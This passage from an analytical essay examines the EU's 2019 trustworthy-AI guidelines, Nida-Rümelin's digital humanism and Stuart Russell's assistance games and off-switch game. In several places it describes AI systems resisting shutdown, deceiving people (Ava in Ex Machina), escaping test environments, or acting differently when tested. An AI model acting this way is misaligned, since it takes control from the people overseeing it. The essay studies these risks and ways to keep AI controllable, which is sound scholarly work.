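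Two people on the official list of members had links to digital humanism. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science at TU Wien, later wrote a chapter for the movement's textbook. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, calls himself the movement's critical friend. The member with the clearest link to the AI safety community was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped to build Skype and co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta report what any of these three thought about the disputed passage. During the public consultation, Köszegi wrote only that the discussions were "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

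### The passage before and after

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. Under the heading "Potential longer-term concerns", the draft listed three developments that seemed very distant but could do great harm.

The first was artificial consciousness. A conscious machine might suffer, and people might have to grant it rights. The second was an artificial moral agent, a system that reaches its own moral judgements and acts on them, which would make it harder to hold people responsible. The third was an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that builds ever more powerful successors without supervision. Such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing guarantees that its goals would survive repeated redesign.

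Only the danger from self-improving AGI clearly belongs to the argument for existential risk, and the draft passage does not mention extinction. But the passage shares that argument's reasoning that when a possible harm is very large, even a low probability justifies some research. The writers told readers that the passage had been "highly controversial" among them and asked for comments.

The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) records more than 500 comments by the deadline of 1 February 2019. The comments did not help settle the disagreements among the expert group's members. Smuha says they contradicted each other just as the members did, most blatantly on AGI and artificial moral agents.

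| | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Developments named | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", in a footnote |
| Why they might be dangerous | A note on each | No explanation |
| Likelihood | Perhaps very low, with very high potential harm | Uncertain, with high impact; "many others" consider the examples unrealistic |
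| What to do | Keep them in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep them in view and assess them regularly |

A short paragraph survived under the old heading, so Klöver and Fanta exaggerate when they write that the section disappeared completely. But the final text no longer explains what the danger was supposed to be. The footnote lists more examples than the draft did, including superintelligence, and gives no reason to worry about any of them.

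Both versions describe AI as specific to one domain and dependent on engineers who specify its targets precisely. This was a fair description of most products in 2019, but it does not fit the general-purpose models that the EU now regulates.

### Who wanted the passage out

According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the Expert Group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta had interviewed Metzinger and other members, but they do not say who told them this. They also quote no reply from Dignum or Floridi, so their account, which may well be true, gives only one side.

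Smuha's article supports part of this account. She confirms how long the argument lasted and adds that disagreements over AGI often did not follow stakeholder groups. Most members accepted that long-term risks should be assessed, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. A threat to leave would also have put pressure on the Expert Group, which would have lost two of the people who had supplied its ethical framework. The draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose main paper has Floridi as its first author and Dignum as a co-author.

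Floridi had published his reasons three years earlier, in an essay for the magazine *Aeon* called "Should We Be Afraid of AI?". He accepted that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but found them utterly implausible, since nobody knows how to begin building one. He also called the fear of them an irresponsible distraction for people in rich societies, who had real problems to address. This is an early form of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk draws effort away from harms already occurring. Dignum's book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats AI systems as artefacts and holds the people who make and use them responsible. On that view, talk of artificial moral agents is not only premature but also gives those people an excuse to avoid responsibility.

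Smuha ends her article similarly, calling AI "nothing more than an application, system or tool". She reasons that if people are intelligent enough to create AI, they must be intelligent enough to govern it. This inference is weak because people have often built things before they understood how to make them safe, and the draft's note on self-improving AGI described a case in which careful designers would still fail.

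A more practical argument for cutting the passage does not depend on any forecast. The guidelines were for organisations that develop or use AI, and a bank checking its credit-scoring software cannot use a warning about machine consciousness. The passage would have fitted better in the recommendations to governments, which fund research and can decide what to prohibit.

### What the AI safety side asked for

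The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who defends the argument for existential risk, was not a member of the expert group. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls that he commented on the draft in January and worked with Metzinger on some text for the guidelines towards the end of the process. None of that text was included, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

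In their consultation submission for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, by contrast, Avin and Belfield did not defend the passage on long-term concerns. They criticised the "robot apocalypse" as a story with obvious shortcomings and suggested describing AI as a dual-use technology, one that can be used for good or bad purposes. They asked the Expert Group to keep robustness and safety as separate requirements and proposed a long list of methods, mostly from a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI. These included mathematical proofs that a system works as intended, security features in AI chips, protection for whistleblowers, monitoring of computing hardware, and "red teams" of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

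This approach seems to have worked better. The final guidelines combine "technical robustness and safety" in one requirement, and they recommend red teams, which Avin and Belfield had listed among the methods missing from the draft. The draft received more than 500 comments, so nobody can say whose led to these changes. Still, tests that companies carry out are more useful to somebody who fears a loss of control than a paragraph on AGI that companies skip.

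### The red lines and "ethics washing"

A red line is a use or capability of AI that is to be forbidden outright, not weighed against benefits. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining such lines. After several workshops they proposed four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
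- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are.

Metzinger says the industry members then pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure of it. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In Wired's *Como las Empresas de Tecnología están configurando las reglas*, a repost of an article from May 2019, she called the work balanced and not tilted toward industry. The evidence for industry's role therefore consists of the accounts of two participants, both critics of the outcome, and a third participant's account conflicts with theirs.

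The draft published in December 2018 already listed the same four subjects under the milder heading "critical concerns" and noted that the members disagreed about them, so the members seem to have argued over the term before the public saw any text. The draft's wording was mild too. On autonomous weapons, AI HLEG supported the European Parliament's call for a common legal position, but also observed that such weapons might reduce civilian harm by "saving selectively children".

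The final guidelines still contain something close to a red line. They state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged this on his slides. But the organisation that wants to build the system decides whether such a trade-off exists, a discretion it would not have had under a list of forbidden uses.

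Within a day of the guidelines' publication, Metzinger protested publicly in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces parts of the article, in which he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them a compromise he was not proud of, but the best text on the subject in the world. His slides define ethics washing, a term Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* had already used in 2018, as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), Metzinger also accused technology companies of funding academic research for the same purpose and wanted universities to take over the debate.

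Smuha answers that critics should not blame the Expert Group for delivering non-binding guidelines, because that is what the Commission had asked for. The Commission had never promised not to legislate, and it had also asked the group for advice on new laws. In June 2019 the group recommended that the Commission explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". Every member, including Metzinger, had signed the guidelines without a dissenting opinion.

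The charge of ethics washing fits some of these events better than others. If companies hoped that ethics would replace a law, they failed, because the EU passed one in 2024. It is more plausible that the guidelines delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the Expert Group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 so that it could finish the guidelines on time. The removal of the long-term passage is hardly an example of ethics washing, because the people said to have insisted on the removal were scholars of AI ethics, and nobody has shown that companies cared much either way.

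Coeckelbergh was less unhappy than Metzinger, and said in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidlines* (2019) that he was proud to have contributed. A year later, after the Commission had published a White Paper on AI without waiting for the Expert Group's final results, the two wrote *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* for Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that members had to read about the White Paper in the press, that it ignored autonomous weapons, and that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Metzinger, who worried about machine consciousness, and Coeckelbergh, a critical friend of digital humanism, agreed on the need for binding rules and independent ethics.

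### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The seven requirements had a longer life than the White Paper suggested. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they are:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
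7. accountability.

Organisations tested a checklist based on the guidelines' seven requirements until December 2019, and the Expert Group published a revised version in July 2020, when its mandate ended. The European Commission later said that the requirements guided its legislation. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said that the obligations for high-risk systems derived from the guidelines. Recital 27 of the Act names the guidelines and lists all seven requirements. A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duties, but several of the requirements also became articles. For high-risk systems, Article 10 covers data governance, Article 13 transparency, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Environmental well-being appears largely in provisions for voluntary codes.

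Article 14 is more specific than either the guidelines or the Vienna Manifesto. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for the tendency to trust a machine too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, these rules address the official who approves whatever the system recommends, but not a system that resists correction. The deleted note on self-improving AGI concerned that second kind of failure, which returned to EU texts only with the later rules for general-purpose models.

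Three of the four proposed red lines also entered the AI Act, in narrower form. Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also forbids the police to identify people remotely in public places in real time, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The fourth red line, on autonomous weapons, is missing because the Act does not apply to military systems. The legislation thus included a good part of what Metzinger had failed to keep in the guidelines. By 2021 he was telling the magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was exactly right and that trustworthy technology could give Europe an advantage over the United States and China.

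### Digital humanism or a parallel development?

The guidelines have much in common with the Vienna Manifesto, above all the demand that people remain in charge. But the manifesto cannot have influenced them. The Expert Group published its draft more than three months before the workshop in Vienna, and that draft already included human oversight among its ten requirements. The manifesto appeared a month after the final guidelines, and nobody who wrote it belonged to the Expert Group.

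The draft starts from the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights, and cites the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine for the "primacy of the human being" during technological change. It takes its ethical principles from AI4People, which had adapted four of its five from medical ethics. The manifesto could draw on the same European tradition of human rights, which is enough to explain most of the resemblance between the two.

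The guidelines and the manifesto also differ. The Expert Group declared that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks on the whole, and hoped that ethics would help Europe develop "a unique brand of AI". The manifesto called on regulators to break the power of technology monopolies, a demand that would probably not have won consensus in the Expert Group, which had members from Google and IBM. The manifesto is also stricter on oversight. It says that automated systems should only support human decisions, while the guidelines allow a person to approve each decision, to monitor the system as it runs, or merely to decide when and how to use it.

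Köszegi and Coeckelbergh may have brought ideas to Brussels that they shared with colleagues in Vienna, but no evidence links either of them to a particular passage. The guidelines fit digital humanism well as a general view of technology, but the movement of that name, centred in Vienna, had barely begun when the Expert Group finished writing them.

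## Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that machines have no aims of their own

The Vienna Manifesto demands that people keep making the important decisions but gives no argument for this. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher in Munich and a former German minister of state for culture, had published one a year earlier with the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld. Their German book won the Bruno Kreisky prize for the best political book of 2018 and came out in English in 2022 as *Digital Humanism*. It is the movement's fullest philosophical statement. Most chapters discuss a science-fiction film, and some of the films raise difficulties for the argument.

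In an interview with bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, Nida-Rümelin called himself the originator of the term "digital humanism", though Doueihi had already used it in French. He gave an online lecture to the Vienna network on 15 December 2020. According to TU Wien's *Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism* (2020), he spoke about the preconditions of human authorship, how digital change affects it, and the ethical consequences.

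Unlike the manifesto, the book takes a position on existential risk. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld trust human reason, so they distance themselves from "apocalyptics". They also think digital technology has limits that no progress will remove, so they distance themselves from "euphorics" too. They list Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Thomas Metzinger of the EU's Expert Group among the people who warn about machines.

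### Human authorship

Nida-Rümelin uses "authorship" to mean people's ability to shape their own lives by weighing reasons. Suppose a father has promised to take one daughter to the cinema and then hears that the other has a high fever. He has a reason to keep his promise and a stronger reason to go to the doctor. Because he can weigh these reasons, other people can ask him to justify what he does, and he is responsible for it.

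Nida-Rümelin thinks no formula can weigh our reasons for acting against each other. Requests, promises, roles such as teacher or parent, and the equal respect we owe to strangers all give us reasons, and these can conflict. Engineers often make a system choose by assigning a value to each possible outcome, weighting it by its probability and picking the option with the highest total. If such a system counted only lives, it would let a badly injured motorcyclist die so that his organs could save several other patients. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object, following the philosopher John Rawls, that this treats separate people as one collective. Each person has only one life, and someone else's gain does not make up for losing it.

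Nida-Rümelin holds that authorship also requires a freedom in which the result stays open until the person has weighed the reasons. He therefore rejects compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if prior causes determine everything they do, although he and Weidenfeld acknowledge that it dominates the current debate. Adding chance to a machine would not make it free, because neither a random result nor a determined one is a decision.

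### The argument in four steps

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not number their steps, and they make the last one mostly in passing, but their argument comes to this:

1. To act, and not merely behave, is to do something for reasons and with intentions.
2. Software can simulate reasons, intentions and feelings but does not have them.
3. Machines are therefore not agents, however capable they become.
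4. People who fear that machines will turn against humanity, or who hope to live on as software, mistake a simulation for the real thing.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call this mistake animism, the belief that lifeless things have souls. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), an inventor predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossils. They dismiss this prediction as an expression of "masochistic fantasies about the extinction of Western civilization".

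Their main target is "strong AI", the thesis that human thinking and computation do not differ in kind. They also reject "weak AI", by which they mean the thesis that computers could in principle simulate everything the human mind does. (Many other writers use "weak AI" for systems built for one narrow task.) In *What is digital humanism*, an article written around 2024, Nida-Rümelin warns of two opposite errors. People may regard ChatGPT as a well-meaning adviser that understands their questions, or they may regard themselves as digital machines. In the second case they would have to give up the idea of open deliberation, and with it personal responsibility.

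### Does software only simulate?

The definition of action in the first step is sensible for ethics and law. In Nida-Rümelin's sense, birds behave but do not act, and the law does not hold them responsible for what they do. It is less clear that determinism disqualifies machines, because if the compatibilists are right, a fully determined being could still weigh reasons. Nida-Rümelin defends the openness of human thought with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that if we could predict all future knowledge, we would already have it, and nothing would be really new. This shows that people cannot foresee their own discoveries, but those discoveries could still be determined, since a determined process can be impossible to predict from the inside.

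Nida-Rümelin relies on John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment to support his claim that software only simulates. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese through a slot. A manual in her own language tells her which characters to send back. Her answers convince a Chinese speaker outside that she knows the language, yet she understands none of them. The usual objection is that the whole room, including the manual, understands Chinese even though the person does not. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld insist that the room as a whole has no intentions or expectations either, but this is the point in dispute.

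Searle later argued that a computer only goes through a series of electrical states, which people interpret as symbols and rules, so it does not even process symbols itself. In his chapter *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin calls this argument "radical, simple, and accurate". He may be right, but a purely physical process that involves no symbols, such as a flood, can still do a great deal of harm.

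The distinction between simulating an ability and having it may also be too simple. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, even though a simulated storm gets no one wet, and planning may be like calculation in this respect. Noller, a philosopher who starts from Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, looks for a third option between weak simulation and strong duplication of human intelligence, as Catrin Misselhorn did earlier in her work on machines that act morally.

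Some of the book's evidence about what machines cannot do is out of date. In 2022 Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld cited the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and said that software failed to recognise a street sign or a house. Current models recognise both. The book's remarks on chess have held up better. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept that a chess program can beat almost anybody without understanding the game, so by their own account a machine can be extremely capable and understand nothing.

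Near the end of the book they concede that software-controlled systems might one day have feelings, beliefs and intentions, and that there is no principled argument that only biological matter can produce them. In the bidt interview, Nida-Rümelin's colleague Klaus Staudacher similarly limits his claim to AI "based on algorithms". The concession is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with their use of mathematical logic, which is supposed to yield a limit for all computers.

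### What Gödel's theorem can prove

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that has explicit rules and is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. For any such system, he could construct a statement, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. A consistent system cannot prove G, so G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence G is true although the formal system cannot prove it. Since a computer program amounts to a formal system, he concluded that no program could match the human mind. Nida-Rümelin accepts this use of the theorem, and he and Weidenfeld think Gödel's and related results conclusively refute weak AI. Nida-Rümelin is agnostic about the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that consciousness itself depends on incompleteness.

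The argument fails when it claims that the mathematician can see that G is true. She can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can normally prove that conditional too. To know that G itself is true, she would have to know that a system able to reproduce all her own reasoning was consistent. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe humanists as fallibilists, who accept that any of their beliefs might be false, so it is hard for them to claim such knowledge.

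In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin also writes that even first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", does not allow algorithms to write proofs. As stated, this is wrong, because a program can generate all possible proofs one after another and will eventually reach a proof of any valid formula. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a formula is valid, so the search may go on forever if the formula is invalid. Human mathematicians have no method for deciding this in every case either, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

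Even if the argument from Gödel worked, it would show only that people can do something computers cannot, not that this ability matters in a struggle for control. A machine that could never recognise the truth of G might still be better than any person at persuasion, weapons design or breaking into computers.

### Resistance without intentions

Even if machines are not agents in Nida-Rümelin's sense, they might still be able to take control. In the film *Ex Machina*, for example, a robot called Ava pretends to love a young programmer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape. She then kills her inventor and leaves Caleb locked in a room to starve. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that Ava has no feelings and was only carrying out a program that made her seek freedom. They may be right, but her lack of feelings would not make her less dangerous to Caleb.

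Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's other examples are similar. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, refuses to let an astronaut back into his spaceship because the astronaut might endanger the mission. VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, uses household robots to confine people to their homes because it has calculated that humanity will otherwise destroy itself. Both machines kill people, although Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny that either can think.

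The confusion comes from two meanings of "aim". For Nida-Rümelin, an aim belongs to somebody who has reasons for it and could reconsider it. The argument for existential risk needs only the looser sense, in which even a chess program aims to win. The researchers who tested whether models would get around a shutdown counted how often the models did so, and those counts do not depend on whether the models had intentions. Similarly, the AI agents that escaped test environments in 2026 hacked other systems whether or not they had intentions.

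*Digitaler Humanismus*, an article from Nida-Rümelin's institute, bidt, argues that people remain responsible because programs such as ChatGPT and the game-playing AlphaZero very efficiently fulfil goals set from outside but cannot question them. This inadvertently comes close to describing the danger Stuart Russell warns about, a capable machine that pursues a fixed objective without questioning it.

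Nida-Rümelin could reply that a machine without intentions is just dangerous technology, like a badly built dam, and that words such as "rebellion" draw attention away from the people who built it. This is a good point about language, and a safety researcher could accept it. But unlike a dam, an AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, and engineers have to plan for that whatever they call it.

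He could also say that people give machines their goals and can therefore change them. This works for a program whose rules somebody wrote down, but less well for a trained system. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that with deep learning, even the programmer may be unable to follow which rules the system has arrived at. Staudacher claims that algorithms decide nothing, because a real decision has a result that nobody knows in advance. This claim runs into the same difficulty, since often nobody knows in advance what a trained model will do.

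His best reply would be to give up the fourth step where it concerns fear and keep the rest. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld end their chapter on HAL with a warning that giving software the power to decide over life and death would "unleash hell on earth". This warning does not depend on machines being conscious. If software cannot weigh reasons, that is a strong argument against putting it in charge of anything important, and an AI safety researcher would agree.

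### Responsibility without control

Nida-Rümelin is firmest about responsibility, which he thinks people cannot pass on to a machine. He therefore opposes treating robots as "e-persons" that could be liable for damage, an idea that a draft report in the European Parliament raised in 2017. Holding people responsible protects victims, since a company could otherwise blame its software. But a person can be fully responsible for a process that nobody can stop, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe a small, real case of this.

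An insurance employee misheard a customer on the phone and entered the wrong policy. The company's software issued a contract the customer had not agreed to, debited his account and kept writing to him for weeks. When he cancelled the direct debit, it sent reminders and then threats of legal action. Everybody involved agreed that there had been a mistake, but the process stopped only when he reached a person who could intervene. The company later admitted that no human had decided on any of these steps.

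In the insurance case, the software had no aims of its own and there was no conflict of interest, yet people lost control of the process for several weeks. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld propose sensible remedies: clearer product liability, labels on letters written by software, and a right to speak to a human being. All of these depend on someone who can still switch the process off. The insurance case had such a person, and the harm was reversible. The fear of existential risk concerns cases where nobody can stop the process and the harm cannot be undone, so establishing who was to blame would help little.

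In a 2024 chapter quoted in Carrigan's *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter write that people are handing over "more and more responsibility" to AI in self-driving cars, recruitment and credit scoring. Taken literally, this contradicts Nida-Rümelin's view that people cannot hand over responsibility. They hand over control but keep the responsibility, whether they want it or not.

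Nida-Rümelin could develop this into a stronger position than the one in the book. If only people can be responsible, nobody should build a system that people will be unable to control, because its builders would be answerable for something they could not influence. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, he says that technology increases human responsibility and that people may not evade it by blaming autonomous machines. A duty to keep AI controllable would be a natural next step, and it would make digital humanism relevant to existential risk without changing its view of the mind.

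### Against transhumanism

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld connect the fear of machines with transhumanist hopes. They accept technology that helps people do more, such as glasses, hearing aids and artificial limbs, and they see obvious benefits in a brain interface that lets a paralysed person move a robotic body. They object when improving human life turns into overcoming the human being, and they appeal to Aristotle's preference for the middle course. They also report a common worry that the rich would upgrade themselves and leave everybody else behind.

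Whether people remain the authors of their actions is a better criterion for limiting technology than moderation, which does not specify a limit. In the 2014 film *RoboCop*, doctors rebuild an injured policeman as a cyborg. He hesitates before shooting because he considers whether it is right, so they add a system that takes over his body in combat and a chip that makes him believe he is still deciding. The artificial body restored some of his authorship, while the chip took it away without his noticing. This distinction is more useful than the one between natural and unnatural technology, and it also applies to people who approve whatever an AI system recommends and think the decision was theirs.

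The book's argument against the hope of immortality is mainly psychological. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an American non-profit, preserves brains after death in the hope that a later generation can revive their owners in a cloned or mechanical body. Following Freud, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call such wishes regressive and narcissistic, since adults should accept that they will die. Even if this is true of the people who have the wish, it does not show that the wish will never come true. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves mention flying as an old fantasy that became a technical and economic reality.

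Their philosophical argument would have worked better here, at least against uploading, the plan to copy a mind into software. If software only simulates thought and feeling, the upload might talk exactly like the dead person without anyone being there to enjoy the extra years. Alcor's plan is harder to refute this way because it keeps the brain. The hope of uploading depends on whether machines can have minds, but the fear of a takeover does not, so the two do not rest on the same confusion.

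Nida-Rümelin's latest statements are more political, but his argument has not changed. In November 2025 he took part in a panel in Vienna called "Digital Humanism – Time to Act", according to TU Wien. HeiCAD, an AI centre at the university in Düsseldorf, announced a keynote by him, probably from 2025 or 2026, as an alternative to "Silicon Valley ideology". In the abstract he accuses Silicon Valley of combining a libertarian belief in pure global markets with Nietzsche's idea of the superhuman. He argues instead that only humans bear responsibility and that they have a duty to design technology humanely. The abstract is about the ideas of people who build AI and does not mention the possibility that they might lose control of it.

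### Lee's coevolution and Belobragina's answer to existential risk

Edward Lee, the manifesto author who thinks that nobody ever controlled technology, moderated Nida-Rümelin's Vienna lecture, according to TU Wien. Lee's book *The Coevolution* (2020) bases his view on a comparison with Darwinian evolution. Engineers introduce variations, much as mutation does in nature, and the products that people adopt survive and spread. The users change as well, and some, for example, can no longer find their way without a phone. Nida-Rümelin holds that people choose their goals and use machines as tools to reach them, whereas Lee thinks the tools also help to shape the goals.

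Lee's comparison helps explain how a system could resist control without intending to. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drug kills the susceptible ones, although no bacterium wants to survive. Software could become hard to remove in a similar way if companies kept the versions that customers depended on most. Lee's view is less helpful on responsibility, because if nobody directs the development of technology, a company can easily say that its product would have come anyway. Nida-Rümelin answers that the people who released the product had reasons, could have weighed them differently, and must account for what they did. The two views are compatible if people are responsible for their own contribution to a process that none of them fully controls.

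Anna Belobragina, a doctoral student in Moscow, presents digital humanism as a direct response to existential risk in *"Digital Humanism" as a Way to Overcome the Existential Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She names Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld as the founders of the concept but takes Bostrom's warnings seriously. She lists four dangers from his work: people could copy an advanced AI without limit, its abilities could jump unexpectedly, it could start to set its own goals, and its thinking could become incomprehensible to us. She proposes teaching AI systems human values, after research into which values people actually hold, and adding outside regulators because the people who supply the data have prejudices.

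Belobragina departs from Nida-Rümelin on the main point of his philosophy. She thinks AI ethics must allow for "a semblance of free will" in machines and cannot consist only of rules for their developers. This lets her discuss a machine that pursues its own course, but it abandons his sharp distinction between simulation and the real thing. She also says that nobody can prevent the technological singularity, a point at which machines transform society and humanity. Digital humanists usually reject this kind of fatalism, which leaves people able only to prepare.

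Belobragina concedes that digital humanism does not yet offer a clear set of tools. Her most concrete proposal is to define an area in which AI may make no decisions and only people can act. Nida-Rümelin could agree, since his theory explains why such decisions belong to people. Neither explains how to keep a system more capable than its supervisors out of that area.

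## Stuart Russell's chapter on control in the digital humanists' book

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed to the digital humanists a way for people to control machines more capable than themselves. He gave an online lecture to the Vienna network on 8 September 2020 and then wrote a chapter for *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2021), which Werthner, Prem, Lee and Ghezzi edited. His contribution is the clearest case of common ground between the movement and the AI safety community.

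Helga Nowotny, a co-author of the Vienna Manifesto, moderated the lecture. In the abstract, published in TU Wien DIGHUM's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence!* (2020), Russell disagreed with AI researchers who dismiss the fear of machines that surpass people. He thought the problem was real and that its technical side could be solved, provided researchers changed their definition of AI.

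### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People give a machine an objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it. A route planner looks for the best route to a destination, and a reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward. Economists and control engineers work in much the same way when they maximise profit or minimise cost.

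In his essay *If We Succeed*, which makes the chapter's argument at greater length, Russell (2022) traces this model to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends. The model suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Russell thinks researchers were mistaken to apply it to machines, which have no such entitlement and should pursue ours.

The mistake does no harm in chess, where the objective is to win. In most other situations, nobody can list everything they care about. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. Hardly anyone would think to mention the colour of the sky when instructing a machine. Even a narrow task such as recommending a medical treatment involves the wishes of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, which the machine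 cannot know in advance.

A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist interference. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for his Vienna lecture, Russell imagines a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it disables its off switch. It also tasers all the other customers at Starbucks, presumably because they are ahead of it in the queue. As with HAL and Ava, whether the robot has aims in Nida-Rümelin's sense makes no difference here.

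Russell's claim that people cannot fully specify their objectives is convincing. His argument that machines would therefore resist human control is weaker, because it assumes a machine that plans far ahead and pursues its one objective regardless of side effects. His statement that the standard model makes a machine takeover "almost inevitable" is too strong a conclusion to draw from this argument.

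### From the manifesto to three principles

In his chapter Russell quotes the manifesto's demand that people shape technologies "in accordance with human values and needs" rather than let technologies shape people. His example of technology shaping people is the software that selects posts on social media, whose objective is usually to maximise clicks. It can do this by learning what people like, but also by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. This second mechanism is plausible, but the chapter's only reference for it is a magazine article that Russell co-wrote, and he says only that it may contribute to polarisation and extremism.

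He then goes beyond the manifesto. Anyone who wants to shape technology by human values must first be able to say what those values are, and Russell thinks people often cannot. Engineers should therefore design machines that respond to human values even though nobody has written them down. He proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
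2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

A person's "preferences" cover everything about the future that matters to them, and "behaviour" includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures.

Werthner and his co-authors wanted legislators, researchers and citizens to control technology from outside, through laws, research and education, whereas Russell wants engineers to build deference into the machine. "It's not AI Ethics, it's AI", he told his Vienna audience, meaning that a machine with the wrong objective is bad AI.

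Russell is less of a digital humanist when he discusses the pace of development. He estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone's living standard to that of a fairly well-off American, a benefit he values at $13.5 quadrillion. He wrote in 2022 that, with so much to gain, the momentum behind AI "appears unstoppable", the kind of statement digital humanists usually object to.

### Assistance games and the off switch

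Russell and his colleagues put the three principles into mathematical form as "assistance games". In the simplest version, a human and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. She knows it is watching, so she may also act to teach it. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, except that employees have interests of their own and this machine has none.

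In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game to study whether such a machine would let people turn it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the human never errs, she will permit the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, more than either alternative, so the machine defers to her.

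The machine does so because the human has information it lacks, so it needs no rule of obedience. Uncertainty alone would not have this effect, because a machine with no chance to learn more could use the average of −2 and act as if it were certain of that figure.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors proved a general version of this result. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the probability of it being bad is very small.

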